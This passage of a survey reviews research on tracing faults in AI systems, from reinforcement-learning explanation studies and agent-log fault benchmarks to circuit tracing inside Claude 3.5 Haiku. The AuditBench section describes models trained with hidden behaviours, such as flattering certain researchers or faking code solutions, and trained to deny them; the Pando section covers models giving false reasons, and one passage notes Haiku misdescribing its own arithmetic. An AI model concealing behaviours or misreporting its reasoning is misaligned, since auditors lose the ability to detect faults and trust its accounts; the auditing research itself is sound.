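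For the fault study, the researchers combined two learned agents. The first drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in a certain lane and next to another car, and then the second took over. In one version, the second agent tried to hit other cars. Participants had to work out the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 clips that a program called HIGHLIGHTS had chosen as the most important.

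All eight ASQ-IT users found the right trigger when they had four to choose from. The next task was harder because they had to come up with the trigger themselves and then test their idea. Six of the eight changed their first answer. Four of them got closer to the truth, and nobody's answer got worse. Five thought of the exact trigger at some point, and four of those submitted it. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users gave up a correct idea for one that was only partly right, because they could not call up the clips that would have confirmed the correct one. Rachum and colleagues point out that the HIGHLIGHTS group had started with better guesses, so ASQ-IT helped people test ideas rather than come up with them.

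The study had only 13 participants, so the size of that benefit is uncertain. Even if none of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had submitted the exact trigger, all four correct answers would fall in the group of eight by chance about 10% of the time. A study this small is more useful for learning how people use a tool and where they get stuck than for measuring how much it helps. The participants learned when the car's behaviour changed, but not why. An internal trace would have recorded the fault itself, which was the handover from one agent to the other.

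Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tested a larger group, 60 people without expertise in machine learning. Participants watched two agents play the video game Space Invaders and tried to tell which one had a faulty sensor. The researchers had made one agent unable to see its own ship. Participants then studied 20 pairs of screens, each showing a moment from the game and a changed version in which the agent would have acted differently.

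For half of the participants, a neural network drew the changed screen. Before seeing these pairs, 17 of the 30 (57%) picked the faulty agent, and afterwards 27 did (90%). Finding the fault was harder. At first, nobody in this group could say which object the agent was blind to, and at the end 60% could. The drawings helped because they never moved the blind agent's ship, which the agent couldn't see and whose position therefore didn't affect what it did.

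The other 30 participants saw changed screens taken from 25 million frames of real play. Their success rate fell from 63% to 47%, although the drop could be due to chance. The closest real screen often differed from the original in many ways, and sometimes the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. This group followed the same procedure without improving, so practice alone probably does not explain the other group's gain.

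### Why a helpful display may not be faithful

In Olson and colleagues' experiment, game screens invented by a network helped people find the agent's fault, while authentic screens did not. The invented screens were imperfect; in another game, the network drew two submarines where only one can exist. Although the invented screens led most people to the right fault, they count as post-hoc explanations because they were not records of the agent's decision process.

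A fake tool that always pointed people to the ship, whatever the agent did, would have helped them name the flaw in this study, because the researchers had planted a fault involving the ship. The same tool would mislead people about an agent that was blind to bullets. An experiment with one planted fault can't distinguish this tool from a faithful one. Researchers need to test several different faults and check the explanation against the agent itself, for instance by moving the ship in a real game and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

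Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, also measured how useful explanations were. They wrote explanations with varying content for a simulated kitchen robot that had stopped in the middle of a task. A short one was "Robot could not find the object." A fuller one added that the robot had finished scanning and that the object was hidden from view. People without technical training were best at identifying the cause and a remedy when the explanation included both the robot's last successful action and the circumstances of the failure. This helps in choosing what to select from a trace. But the researchers already knew the cause when they wrote the explanations, so the result doesn't show that a robot could have supplied that cause.

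Another limitation of planted faults is that participants usually know a fault exists, and often roughly what kind. Olson and colleagues told people that one agent had a malfunctioning sensor and gave them four objects to choose from. The warehouse engineer doesn't know whether to suspect the camera, the label network or a forgotten rule, and may have to deal with two faults at once. These experiments can show that a display makes a certain fault easier to find, but success rates in ordinary work are likely to be lower.

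### Language models as debuggers

Researchers can also give the trace to a language model and ask it to repair the program, which makes it easy to repeat an experiment many times. *debug-gym* (2025) gave language-model agents the standard Python debugger, which lets them pause a program and look at its variables, and tested them on three sets of debugging tasks. According to Rachum and colleagues, access to the debugger raised scores on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults from open-source projects. But even the strongest models made only limited use of it, and cheaper ones did worse. The researchers suspect that models have seen too few examples of people debugging step by step. The models tested were from early 2025, and newer ones may use the debugger better.

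Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, put the trace in the model's prompt instead of letting the model choose what to inspect with a debugger. They stepped through each faulty program on a test it failed, recorded every change to its variables, and compared prompts with and without this record. According to Rachum and colleagues' summary, adding full traces helped in only two of six combinations of model and task set.

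One possible reason is length. If a loop runs 1,000 times and changes three variables each time, the trace has 3,000 entries, of which perhaps one matters. *NExT* (2024), an earlier project on the same task, judged full traces too long and too expensive to include in a model's instructions, and instead wrote the variables' values as short comments next to the relevant lines of code. The result from Haque and colleagues is therefore evidence against giving a model the full trace, but not against tracing itself. The Whyline records nearly everything but shows the programmer only the events relevant to one question.

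### Reading a model's internals or just asking it questions

When the faulty system is a language model, an investigator can question it or use tools that read its activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that auditors need access to a model's internals. Questioning can reveal a failure only if someone finds an input that triggers it, while understanding the model's computation could also provide evidence that a failure does not exist. Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured how much today's tools for reading internals add.

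In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit to that behaviour. For example, one version gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another faked solutions to impossible programming problems. A second language model investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if one of the guesses was right.

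| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

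The three best methods did not use the model's internals. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with such tools. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one with a naturally occurring fault, so a tool that succeeds on one type might fail in practice.

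Sheshadri and colleagues also looked at why good evidence did not always lead to a right answer. For the model that faked programming solutions, one tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong hint, the investigator went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, the tool was misleading. Models whose activations had been altered to make them more honest often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false confessions.

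The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might make better use of the hints. The 896 runs per set of tools make the averages fairly precise, but they cover only 14 behaviours. AuditBench also tests whether an investigator can identify what a model tends to do, which an engineer needs to know before tracing can begin. It does not test whether the investigator can find the internal event that caused a particular answer.

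### Models that give true, false or no explanations

If a model truthfully explains its own rule, an investigator can learn the rule by asking, and a tool that reads activations can seem useful without adding anything. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the input's ten named fields. For example, a rule might depend on how closely people are supervising the model, whether logging is on, and how risky a request is.

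A third of the models learned to give the true reason for their answers, a third learned to give a false reason based on other fields, and the rest learned only the answers. The investigator, again a language model, saw ten inputs with a model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool. It then had to predict that model's answers to other inputs.

Zhong and colleagues also calculated the most that a tool could add. Let *D* be the ten examples, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the listed information. Then

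Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

where *I* measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer to someone who already has the rest. If the model's explanation already contains the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can improve on it.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The margins of error are about two points either way.

| What the investigator had besides the ten examples | No explanation learned | True reasons | False reasons |
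|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The investigator did best with the model's own explanation when it was true, but did slightly worse with a false explanation than with none, and named the irrelevant fields more often than chance would predict. True and false explanations were equally confident and had the same form, so the investigator could not tell them apart by how they were written.

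Relevance patching and gradients, which both estimate how strongly each field influenced the answer, were the only tools that helped consistently. They helped more with finding the relevant fields than with predicting answers. For models that had learned no explanation, relevance patching raised a score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. An engineer could use these results to choose which fields to check, but they don't explain what went wrong. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing are meant to come closer to showing the decision steps by identifying features and the links between them, but their output did not reliably help.

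Knowing what kind of rule to expect helped nearly as much as using the best tool. A simple program that assumed the rule was a small decision tree scored between 76.3% and 78.5% without looking inside the model.

The researchers also had a coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to build a better investigator. The agent ran 78 experiments but raised accuracy by only one or two points over relevance patching.

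Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which struggle with such simple rules are unlikely to solve harder cases. That is plausible, but these cases may be unusually unfavourable to some tools. Other researchers had built the sparse autoencoders for the original model, before it learned the hidden rule, so the autoencoders may have had no feature for the rule. The experiment also can't show whether a tool described the network wrongly or the investigator failed to use a correct description.

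Neither *Pando* nor *AuditBench* tested whether access to internals could help rule out a failure. *Pando* does offer some support for giving auditors that access, since gradients and relevance patching both require it.

### Scoring an explanation by the repair

All these experiments stop before the repair or, like those of Haque and colleagues, concern ordinary code. EvalXRL, which Rachum and colleagues proposed in 2026, is a design for testing explanations of reinforcement-learning agents by how well someone can repair the agent with them. A language model acts as the engineer. It receives a deliberately broken agent, the training code and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. It then changes the code or retrains the agent, and the repair receives a score:

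score = (*P*ᵣ − *P*ᵦ) / (*P*₀ − *P*ᵦ)

Here *P*ᵣ is the repaired agent's performance, *P*ᵦ the broken agent's, and *P*₀ that of an agent without the fault. The main score ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a warehouse robot delivers 100 crates an hour without the fault, 60 with it, and 80 after an engineer repairs it using an explanation. The score is 20/40 = 0.5. If the same engineer gets it to 70 crates without an explanation, that repair scores 0.25, so the explanation adds 0.25.

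One planned fault makes an agent short-sighted by setting its discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99. The agent moves over a grid with treasures worth 10 or 1, and multiplies a reward's value by this factor for every step it has to wait. With the fault, a large treasure five steps away is worth 10 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.02 to the agent and a small one two steps away is worth 0.3² = 0.09, so it goes for the small one. With the correct factor, the values would be about 9.5 and 0.98. An explanation that shows the agent collecting only small treasures might lead the engineer to the discount factor.

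Two comparison conditions set the expected range of results. The engineer gets no explanation method in one and a plain description of the fault in the other. Rachum and colleagues expect that even the description will not always lead to a perfect repair, because implementing a fix can be harder than finding the cause. They also predict that at least one method will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause.

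One drawback of using the score to judge tracing explanations is that the engineer never has to name the fault. A model that recognises a common programming mistake, or retrains the agent with standard settings, could get full marks without identifying why the agent failed. Comparing the score with that of an engineer without explanations partly corrects for this. Also, a good score would show only that the explanation was useful to a language model, so the researchers suggest checking the results in interviews with about 12 people who know software engineering. The paper presents the design and its predictions, and leaves the pilot run to a follow-up.

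## Tests of fault-finding in the logs of language-model agents

EvalXRL scores the repair without requiring the engineer to name the fault. In other tests, a language model, or a program built around one, receives the log of an agent that failed and has to name the component and the earliest step that decided the failure.

A language-model agent's log contains the task, the messages the model produced, the tools it called and the results they returned. It may also include written reasoning and the notes the agent saved to memory. Many monitoring programs divide the log into spans, each of which records one timed operation, such as a call to the model, with its input, its output and an identifier. If several agents work together, the log also records which agent wrote each message.

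In *From Trace to Fix*, Huang and Lim (2026) describe a run in which an agent had to recover missing database records. The database program, SQLite, can write new records to a side file, the write-ahead log, before it merges them into the main file. Six records existed only in the side file.

| Tool call | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent listed the files. The main file had 8,192 bytes and the side file 16,512. |
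| 2 | The agent opened the database with SQLite, which deleted the side file. |
| 9 | The agent tried to back up the side file, too late. |
| 38 | The agent had rebuilt a side file, and SQLite deleted it in the same way. |
| 95 | The agent correctly explained why the side file kept disappearing. |
| End | The agent ran out of time and failed the task. |

SQLite reported no error at call 2, so a search for error messages would miss that call. The failure became visible more than 90 calls later. A good fault-finder should still name call 2, because the agent could have copied the side file first.

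### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs. In each run, a team of agents tried to answer a question, for example by searching the web. For 126 of the logs, an algorithm assembled a separate team for each question, and these logs have five to ten steps. The other 58 logs have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

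The right answer for each log is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which is a version of the but-for test. Three specialists applied this test by reading the logs, which took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. Each labelled a third of the logs and marked between 15% and 30% of them as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked each other's remaining labels. This makes the labels more consistent, but it doesn't show how often two people working alone would have picked the same step.

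The researchers then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it flagged a decisive mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over tests in which GPT-4o was and was not given the correct answer to the team's question.

| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, assembled teams | Step, Magentic-One |
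|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

Averaged over the two kinds of team, the best method for finding the agent at fault was right in 53.5% of cases. The best method for finding the faulty step was right in 14.2%, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. GPT-4o was therefore clearly useful for finding the agent but hardly better than chance at finding the step, especially in short logs.

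Reading the whole log helped identify the agent at fault, probably because the model could compare what all the agents had done. It made finding the exact step harder, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding one detail in a long text. In logs with more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. The two reasoning models they tested, o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not solve the problem either; o1 reached 13.8% on the Magentic-One logs. *AgenTracer*, a later project, reports that reasoning models generally score below 10% on this kind of task.

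An approximate answer can still save a developer work. When the whole-log method missed the faulty step in a Magentic-One log, it was often close, and it came within five steps in 43% of cases. All three methods also identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault in Magentic-One. A developer could therefore use them to decide which agent to improve first, even though many of the diagnoses were wrong.

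### TRAIL

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, asked for every error in a log instead of a single decisive step. Their 148 logs, from agents that searched for information or fixed faults in software, contain 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per log.

In one of the programming logs, an agent tried to print the first 20 entries in a list of files. The list was stored as a single piece of text, so the agent printed its first 20 characters instead, one per line ("D", "i", "r", "e", "c" and so on). The labellers recorded this as a low-impact formatting error.

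Four people with experience in software engineering labelled the logs. Machine-learning researchers then reviewed 63 of them and changed the labels of about 5.5% of the spans, which Deshpande and colleagues interpret as high agreement. This is a weaker test of agreement than independent labelling, because the reviewers started from existing labels. Only 29% of spans contain an error, so there was little to disagree about on most of them.

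The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.6% for locating errors in the search logs and 23.8% in the programming logs. When it also had to name the type of error, its scores fell to 18.3% and 5.0%. The programming logs average more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process them.

A high score on TRAIL would show that a model can list errors thoroughly, but not that it can identify which ones determined the outcome. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the errors listed in TRAIL, and many of these did little harm.

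### Scores in 2026

Scores are higher in more recent tests. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 logs of failed attempts by eight models to answer difficult questions by searching the web. The average log has 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, three quarters of which are search results and web pages. The fault-finder has to identify the critical step, choose one of six types of cause, and propose a repair. It is told that the answer was wrong but isn't given the right one.

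The researchers' program, SearchAuditor, has a language model examine each log in three ways. First, the model reads the log without restrictions. Second, it looks for conditions in the question that the agent never confirmed, and traces each back to the decision that took it for granted. Third, it follows the search forwards to find the first decision that sent it in the wrong direction. The model then compares the three reports with the original messages around each suspected step. It can accept a finding that appears in only one report if the messages support it.

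| Result with GPT-5.5 | Best earlier method | SearchAuditor |
|---|---|---|
| Exact critical step | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| Step within the range the labeller accepted | 51.9% | 58.7% |
| Acceptable step, right type of cause and good repair | 26.6% | 32.3% |

About half of the messages in a log come from the agent, so picking one of these at random in a log of average length would find the exact step about 3% of the time. These results are much better than both that and GPT-4o's results on Who&When. Most of the progress probably comes from better models or from differences between the logs, since earlier methods reached 39.0% with GPT-5.5.

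The scores may overstate how well fault-finding works in everyday use. Liang and colleagues included only failures whose critical step a person could identify from the log, and only models that reveal their written reasoning. One person labelled each case after a language model had flagged places to check, so some labels may reflect what a language model tends to flag.

### Finding the deleted side file

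A program can also organise the log before a language model looks for the fault. Huang and Lim's TRACE makes a ledger of what each step read and changed. The ledger links each step to the earlier steps that wrote the data it used, and it records the version of every file. If a file changes, TRACE marks any evidence that depended on the old version as out of date. It then lists the task requirements that are still unmet and prompts a language model to identify the past events that best explain why.

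Applied to the SQLite run, the method would work roughly like this:

1. The unmet requirement is to recover the six missing records.
2. These records were in the side file, so the model looks for steps that affected this file.
3. Call 0 only listed it, and call 9 tried to copy it when it was already gone. Calls 2 and 38 deleted it.
4. By call 38, the original side file no longer existed, so call 2 is the likely fault.
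5. An engineer can test this by restoring the files as they were before call 2, copying the side file, and letting the agent continue.

This works only if the ledger includes the deletion. The command at call 2 names the main database file, and SQLite deleted the side file as a side effect. A ledger that listed only the files named in each command could omit the deletion, so the program would also have to compare the folder before and after each call.

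In a test with 200 failed runs, TRACE's first suggestion was right in 68% of cases, compared with 42% for a model that only read the log. A method that relied only on the links between steps reached 24%. The model reached 43% when given TRACE's information about unmet requirements as plain text, without the ledger. These results suggest that accuracy depends on both the ledger and the model's judgement. They are preliminary, because Huang and Lim describe their full collection of 1,500 logs as planned, and some values in their figures are targets rather than measurements.

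### Slicing a log by component

Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes*, use backward slicing in their system, STRACE. A language model first reads the agent's source code and maps the data and control dependencies between its components. STRACE then follows these dependencies back from the component where the failure appeared, keeps only the logged steps connected to it, and looks for the first mistake among them. In one illustration, a code interpreter crashes at step 50 because a planner gave it a wrong value at step 5.

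Slicing works well when an agent explores several independent branches, because a failure in one branch doesn't depend on the others. It would probably remove little from the SQLite run, in which one agent made every decision with access to the earlier results.

STRACE uses its diagnoses to write new rules for the component at fault. On tasks that require proving programs correct, these rules raised the agent's success rate from 42.5% to 58.5%, while the best alternative reached 47.2%. On questions that require several documents, the rate rose from 37.0% to 68.5%, but adding examples to the instructions was enough to reach 60.0%. As with EvalXRL's score, a higher success rate does not show that the diagnosis was right.

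### Graphs of how errors spread

Identifying a single faulty step doesn't show how one mistake led to the next. In *From Anomalies to Failures*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore use a program called CEG-Agent to draw a graph of each failed run. The graph distinguishes between failures, errors that contributed to them, and anomalies, which are odd but harmless. Arrows show which errors caused or worsened others. For the SQLite run, one arrow might lead from the error at call 2 to the repeated deletion at call 38, and another from there to the failure. Listing the same folder several times for no reason would be an anomaly.

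To test CEG-Agent, the researchers built CEG-Bench from 150 logs of failed runs. Two AI programs, Claude Code and Codex, revised a draft graph for each log until neither objected, and the researchers kept the 100 logs on which the two agreed. CEG-Agent's graphs scored higher than those of competing programs, including Claude Code and Codex, by an average of 9.0 points under lenient scoring and 4.9 points under strict scoring.

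Dropping a third of the logs for lack of agreement probably removed many of the hardest cases. The AI labels had a similarity score of 71.5 when compared with graphs that human experts had checked, so a program that matches these labels perfectly could still differ from the experts.

AI judges can also rate diagnoses too generously. In *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, six specialists and a language model rated reports about failed runs. The specialists gave one set of reports an average of 40 points out of 100, while the language model gave the same set 80.7.

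### Comparing what the agent assumed with what it knew

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, look for steps at which an agent acted without sufficient grounds. Their program splits the task into separate requirements. After each step, it asks three questions about every requirement:

- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
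- Do the agent's own notes or messages support this?
- Does a result from a tool support it?

Suppose a user wants a hotel with parking, and the agent books one although no search result mentions parking. The agent has treated the requirement as met without evidence. The opposite mismatch occurs if a search result confirms the parking but the agent keeps looking for it. Each answer has to cite a particular place in the log so that a reader can check it.

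The evidence also has to be current. When the SQLite agent tried to copy the side file at call 9, it had seen the file in the folder at call 0, but that evidence was out of date. TRACE tracks file versions for this reason.

Vineis and colleagues designed their method mainly to explain an agent's behaviour to users. They say a mismatch alone does not establish that the tools failed or that the agent's knowledge was wrong. An agent can guess correctly without evidence, or follow good evidence to a wrong answer. In their tests, human and AI judges found the method's explanations more faithful to the log than those of a language model that simply described it. An explanation that matches the log may still not match the computation inside the model.

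### Changing a step and running the agent again

All these methods produce a hypothesis about the fault. Testing it requires changing the suspected step and rerunning the agent, or at least checking the state the agent left behind. *AgenTracer* uses such experiments to label logs. It replays failed runs with changes, and also inserts faults so that their location is known. A small language model then learns from these labels to find faults by reading logs, without rerunning the agent. Inserted faults may be easier to spot than those agents produce naturally.

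Huang and Lim found that TRACE named the labelled event 68.0% of the time, and that independent checks supported its diagnosis within a fixed budget 60.5% of the time. The model that simply read the log scored 42.0% and 31.0% on the same measures. Organising the log therefore improved the diagnoses by both measures, but some plausible ones remained unconfirmed.

They also gave several repair methods the same confirmed diagnoses for 120 failed runs. When the original agent simply continued, it completed 35.0% of the tasks. The best method completed 67.5%, so about a third still failed even though the fault was known. One reason is that diagnosis leaves less time and money for repair. A method that always chose the most informative check completed 50.0% of the tasks, and 61.7% when it had to save part of its budget for repairs.

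When the original agent continued, it completed 42 tasks but removed the problem it was supposed to fix in only 35 runs. So it succeeded in at least seven runs with that problem still present. Either the problem did not prevent success in those runs, or the check that detected it was wrong.

Liang and colleagues also tested their repairs by resuming failed searches by the model Kimi K2.6 with SearchAuditor's advice. Of these searches, 17.4% then succeeded, which raised overall accuracy from 34.0% to 45.1%. Some might have succeeded on a second attempt without advice, just as about one in five failures disappeared when SymTrace replayed runs unaltered.

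These results measure different things, so they do not show whether reading or intervening is better at finding faults. In practice, the two work well together. Reading can narrow 97 calls down to a few suspects with little effort, and an engineer can then test those by running the agent again.

### Is there one decisive step?

Most of these tests assume that a single step caused the failure. Suppose a research agent copies the year 1968 as 1986 at step 4, and a checking agent, whose job is to compare every number with its source, approves the answer at step 12. Correcting either step would have prevented the wrong answer. Who&When would count step 4 as the cause because it came first, but a developer might prefer to improve the checker, which could then catch other mistakes too.

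If the research agent had miscopied two numbers and the answer depended on both, the but-for test would miss both faults, as it did with the misread label and forgotten rule in the warehouse case. A graph like those in CEG-Bench can show both faults.

Another problem with the definition in Who&When is that it lets the labeller correct a mistake and then correct all later actions too. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any solvable task decisive, even a typing error that the agent quickly fixed. People would not label such an error decisive, so the labels must depend partly on their judgement of which mistakes mattered.

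The written instructions to the labellers confirm this. Labellers had to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, even if no agent had made an obvious one. The most serious mistake is not always the earliest decisive one, so two careful people could give different answers.

A fault-finder may therefore lose points for naming a step that a developer could usefully repair. Liang and colleagues reduce this problem by accepting a range of steps around the critical one, which raises SearchAuditor's score by almost 14 points. SearchAuditor still chose a step outside that range in 41% of cases, so ambiguous labels are unlikely to explain all of its mistakes.

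### Knowing where an agent erred without knowing why

Sometimes the log does not contain enough information to judge a step. When an agent failed to find a fact on a website, the labellers of Who&When had to visit the site to see whether the fact was there. The labellers of TRAIL did not check anything outside the logs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for recording only what the agents produced, without the inputs and context that developers use to look for faults. If an agent ignored an instruction, for example, a developer needs to know whether the instruction reached it.

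More complete logs would solve that problem, but they would not show why the model chose a particular action. The types of cause in SearchAuditor's test, such as "Constraint Neglect", describe what the agent did wrong, not what in the model caused the error.

The same question arises in the SQLite run. At call 95, the agent could explain why the side file kept disappearing. If it had worked this out only from the repeated deletions, a warning in the instructions might be enough. If the model had learned it in training but failed to use it at call 2, a warning might fail too, and it would be safer to have the surrounding program copy all the files before the agent touches the database. The agent's written reasoning at call 2 might contain a clue, if it matches what the model computed. Otherwise, an engineer would have to try both repairs or examine the model's activations at that call.

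## Laboratory studies that trace computation inside trained networks

An engineer who wants to examine the activations behind a decision, such as the SQLite agent's call 2, first has to turn them into something readable. The best-developed method for language models is circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic published. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

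### From activations to an attribution graph

Each layer of such a model has two main parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of units called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. The units in the MLPs are as hard to read as *A*, *B* and *C* in the small label network. Circuit tracing therefore replaces them before looking for links:

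1. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to produce the same outputs as the MLPs. Training penalises it for activating many features at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token. For the label network, a transcoder might have four features (8, 3, strap and rip) in place of the three mixed units.
2. They label the features by looking at the texts that activate each one and the words it makes more likely.
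3. For the prompt they want to study, they measure how far the transcoder's outputs differ from those of the original MLPs. They add these differences back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and copy the attention from the original run. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the original model's output for this prompt.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
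5. They remove the features and links that had little influence on the answer. What remains is an attribution graph.
6. They group features with similar roles, and test the graph by changing the activations of these groups in the original model.

The contribution of a feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

contribution = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection between the two for this prompt. Because the attention is fixed and the transcoder has replaced the MLPs, the contributions to a feature simply add up. Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a "say a capital" feature, and 0.5 from an error node. "Texas" then supplies half of the total of 4. If "say Austin" in turn supplies 60% of the input to the answer, the path from "Texas" through "say Austin" accounts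 for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of it.

To prune the graph, a program adds up the shares of all the paths from each feature to the answer. This resembles backward slicing, except that the links have strengths, so the program can drop weak ones. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The graph may still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so the researchers group features by hand.

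### Testing the links in the original model

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". They tested this by suppressing the "Dallas" features in the original model, which weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

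"Dallas is in Texas" is a decision step. If the model had named the wrong capital, an engineer could check whether it had placed Dallas in the wrong state or confused the capitals of two states. The graph also contains a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

A graph can also show alternatives that the model represented but did not output. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit". In a test on 25 poems, they activated features for a new final word, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. However, they found such planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either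 the model does not always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and the graph shows two main paths to this answer. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for adding 6 and 9, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

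Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of one group of activations at a time. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened but the size estimate largely survived. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment therefore supports the division into two paths better than it supports any exact account of how they combine.

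The feature for adding 6 and 9 also works in other contexts. It was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the answer to 1998. The explanation thus predicted the model's behavior on a very different input, which is a stronger test than another sum in the same format.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The graph for this conversation contained the same paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain sums from texts in which people describe their own methods, but learning to do sums in a different way.

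If the model had answered 85, an engineer who believed its account would suspect that it forgot to carry the 1. Using the graph, the engineer would instead conclude that the last-digit path had worked correctly and that the fault was more likely in the size estimate.

Addition is an unusually easy case for labelling features, because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features when they used only ordinary texts. For example, they took the feature for adding 6 and 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5". They expect accurate labelling to be much harder in areas such as harmful requests, where nobody can list all the cases.

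### How often the graphs helped

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the replacement models match the originals, and some of their measurements come from a smaller, 18-layer research model.

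| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Error in reproducing the MLP outputs of Haiku | 21.7% |
| The same for the 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Prompts for which the uncorrected replacement chose the same next token as the 18-layer model | 50% |
| Correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it | 0.72 |

The 50% figure comes from fairly difficult prompts, which the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. In one example graph, features and prompt words supplied 80% of the input to the nodes, with each node weighted by its importance. However, only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt. The rest began in error nodes, which have no inputs and so can't be traced further.

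Predictions also become less accurate over more layers. When the researchers changed an activation in both the original and the replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph may therefore correctly show that "Texas" affects the next step but misstate how much it affects the answer.

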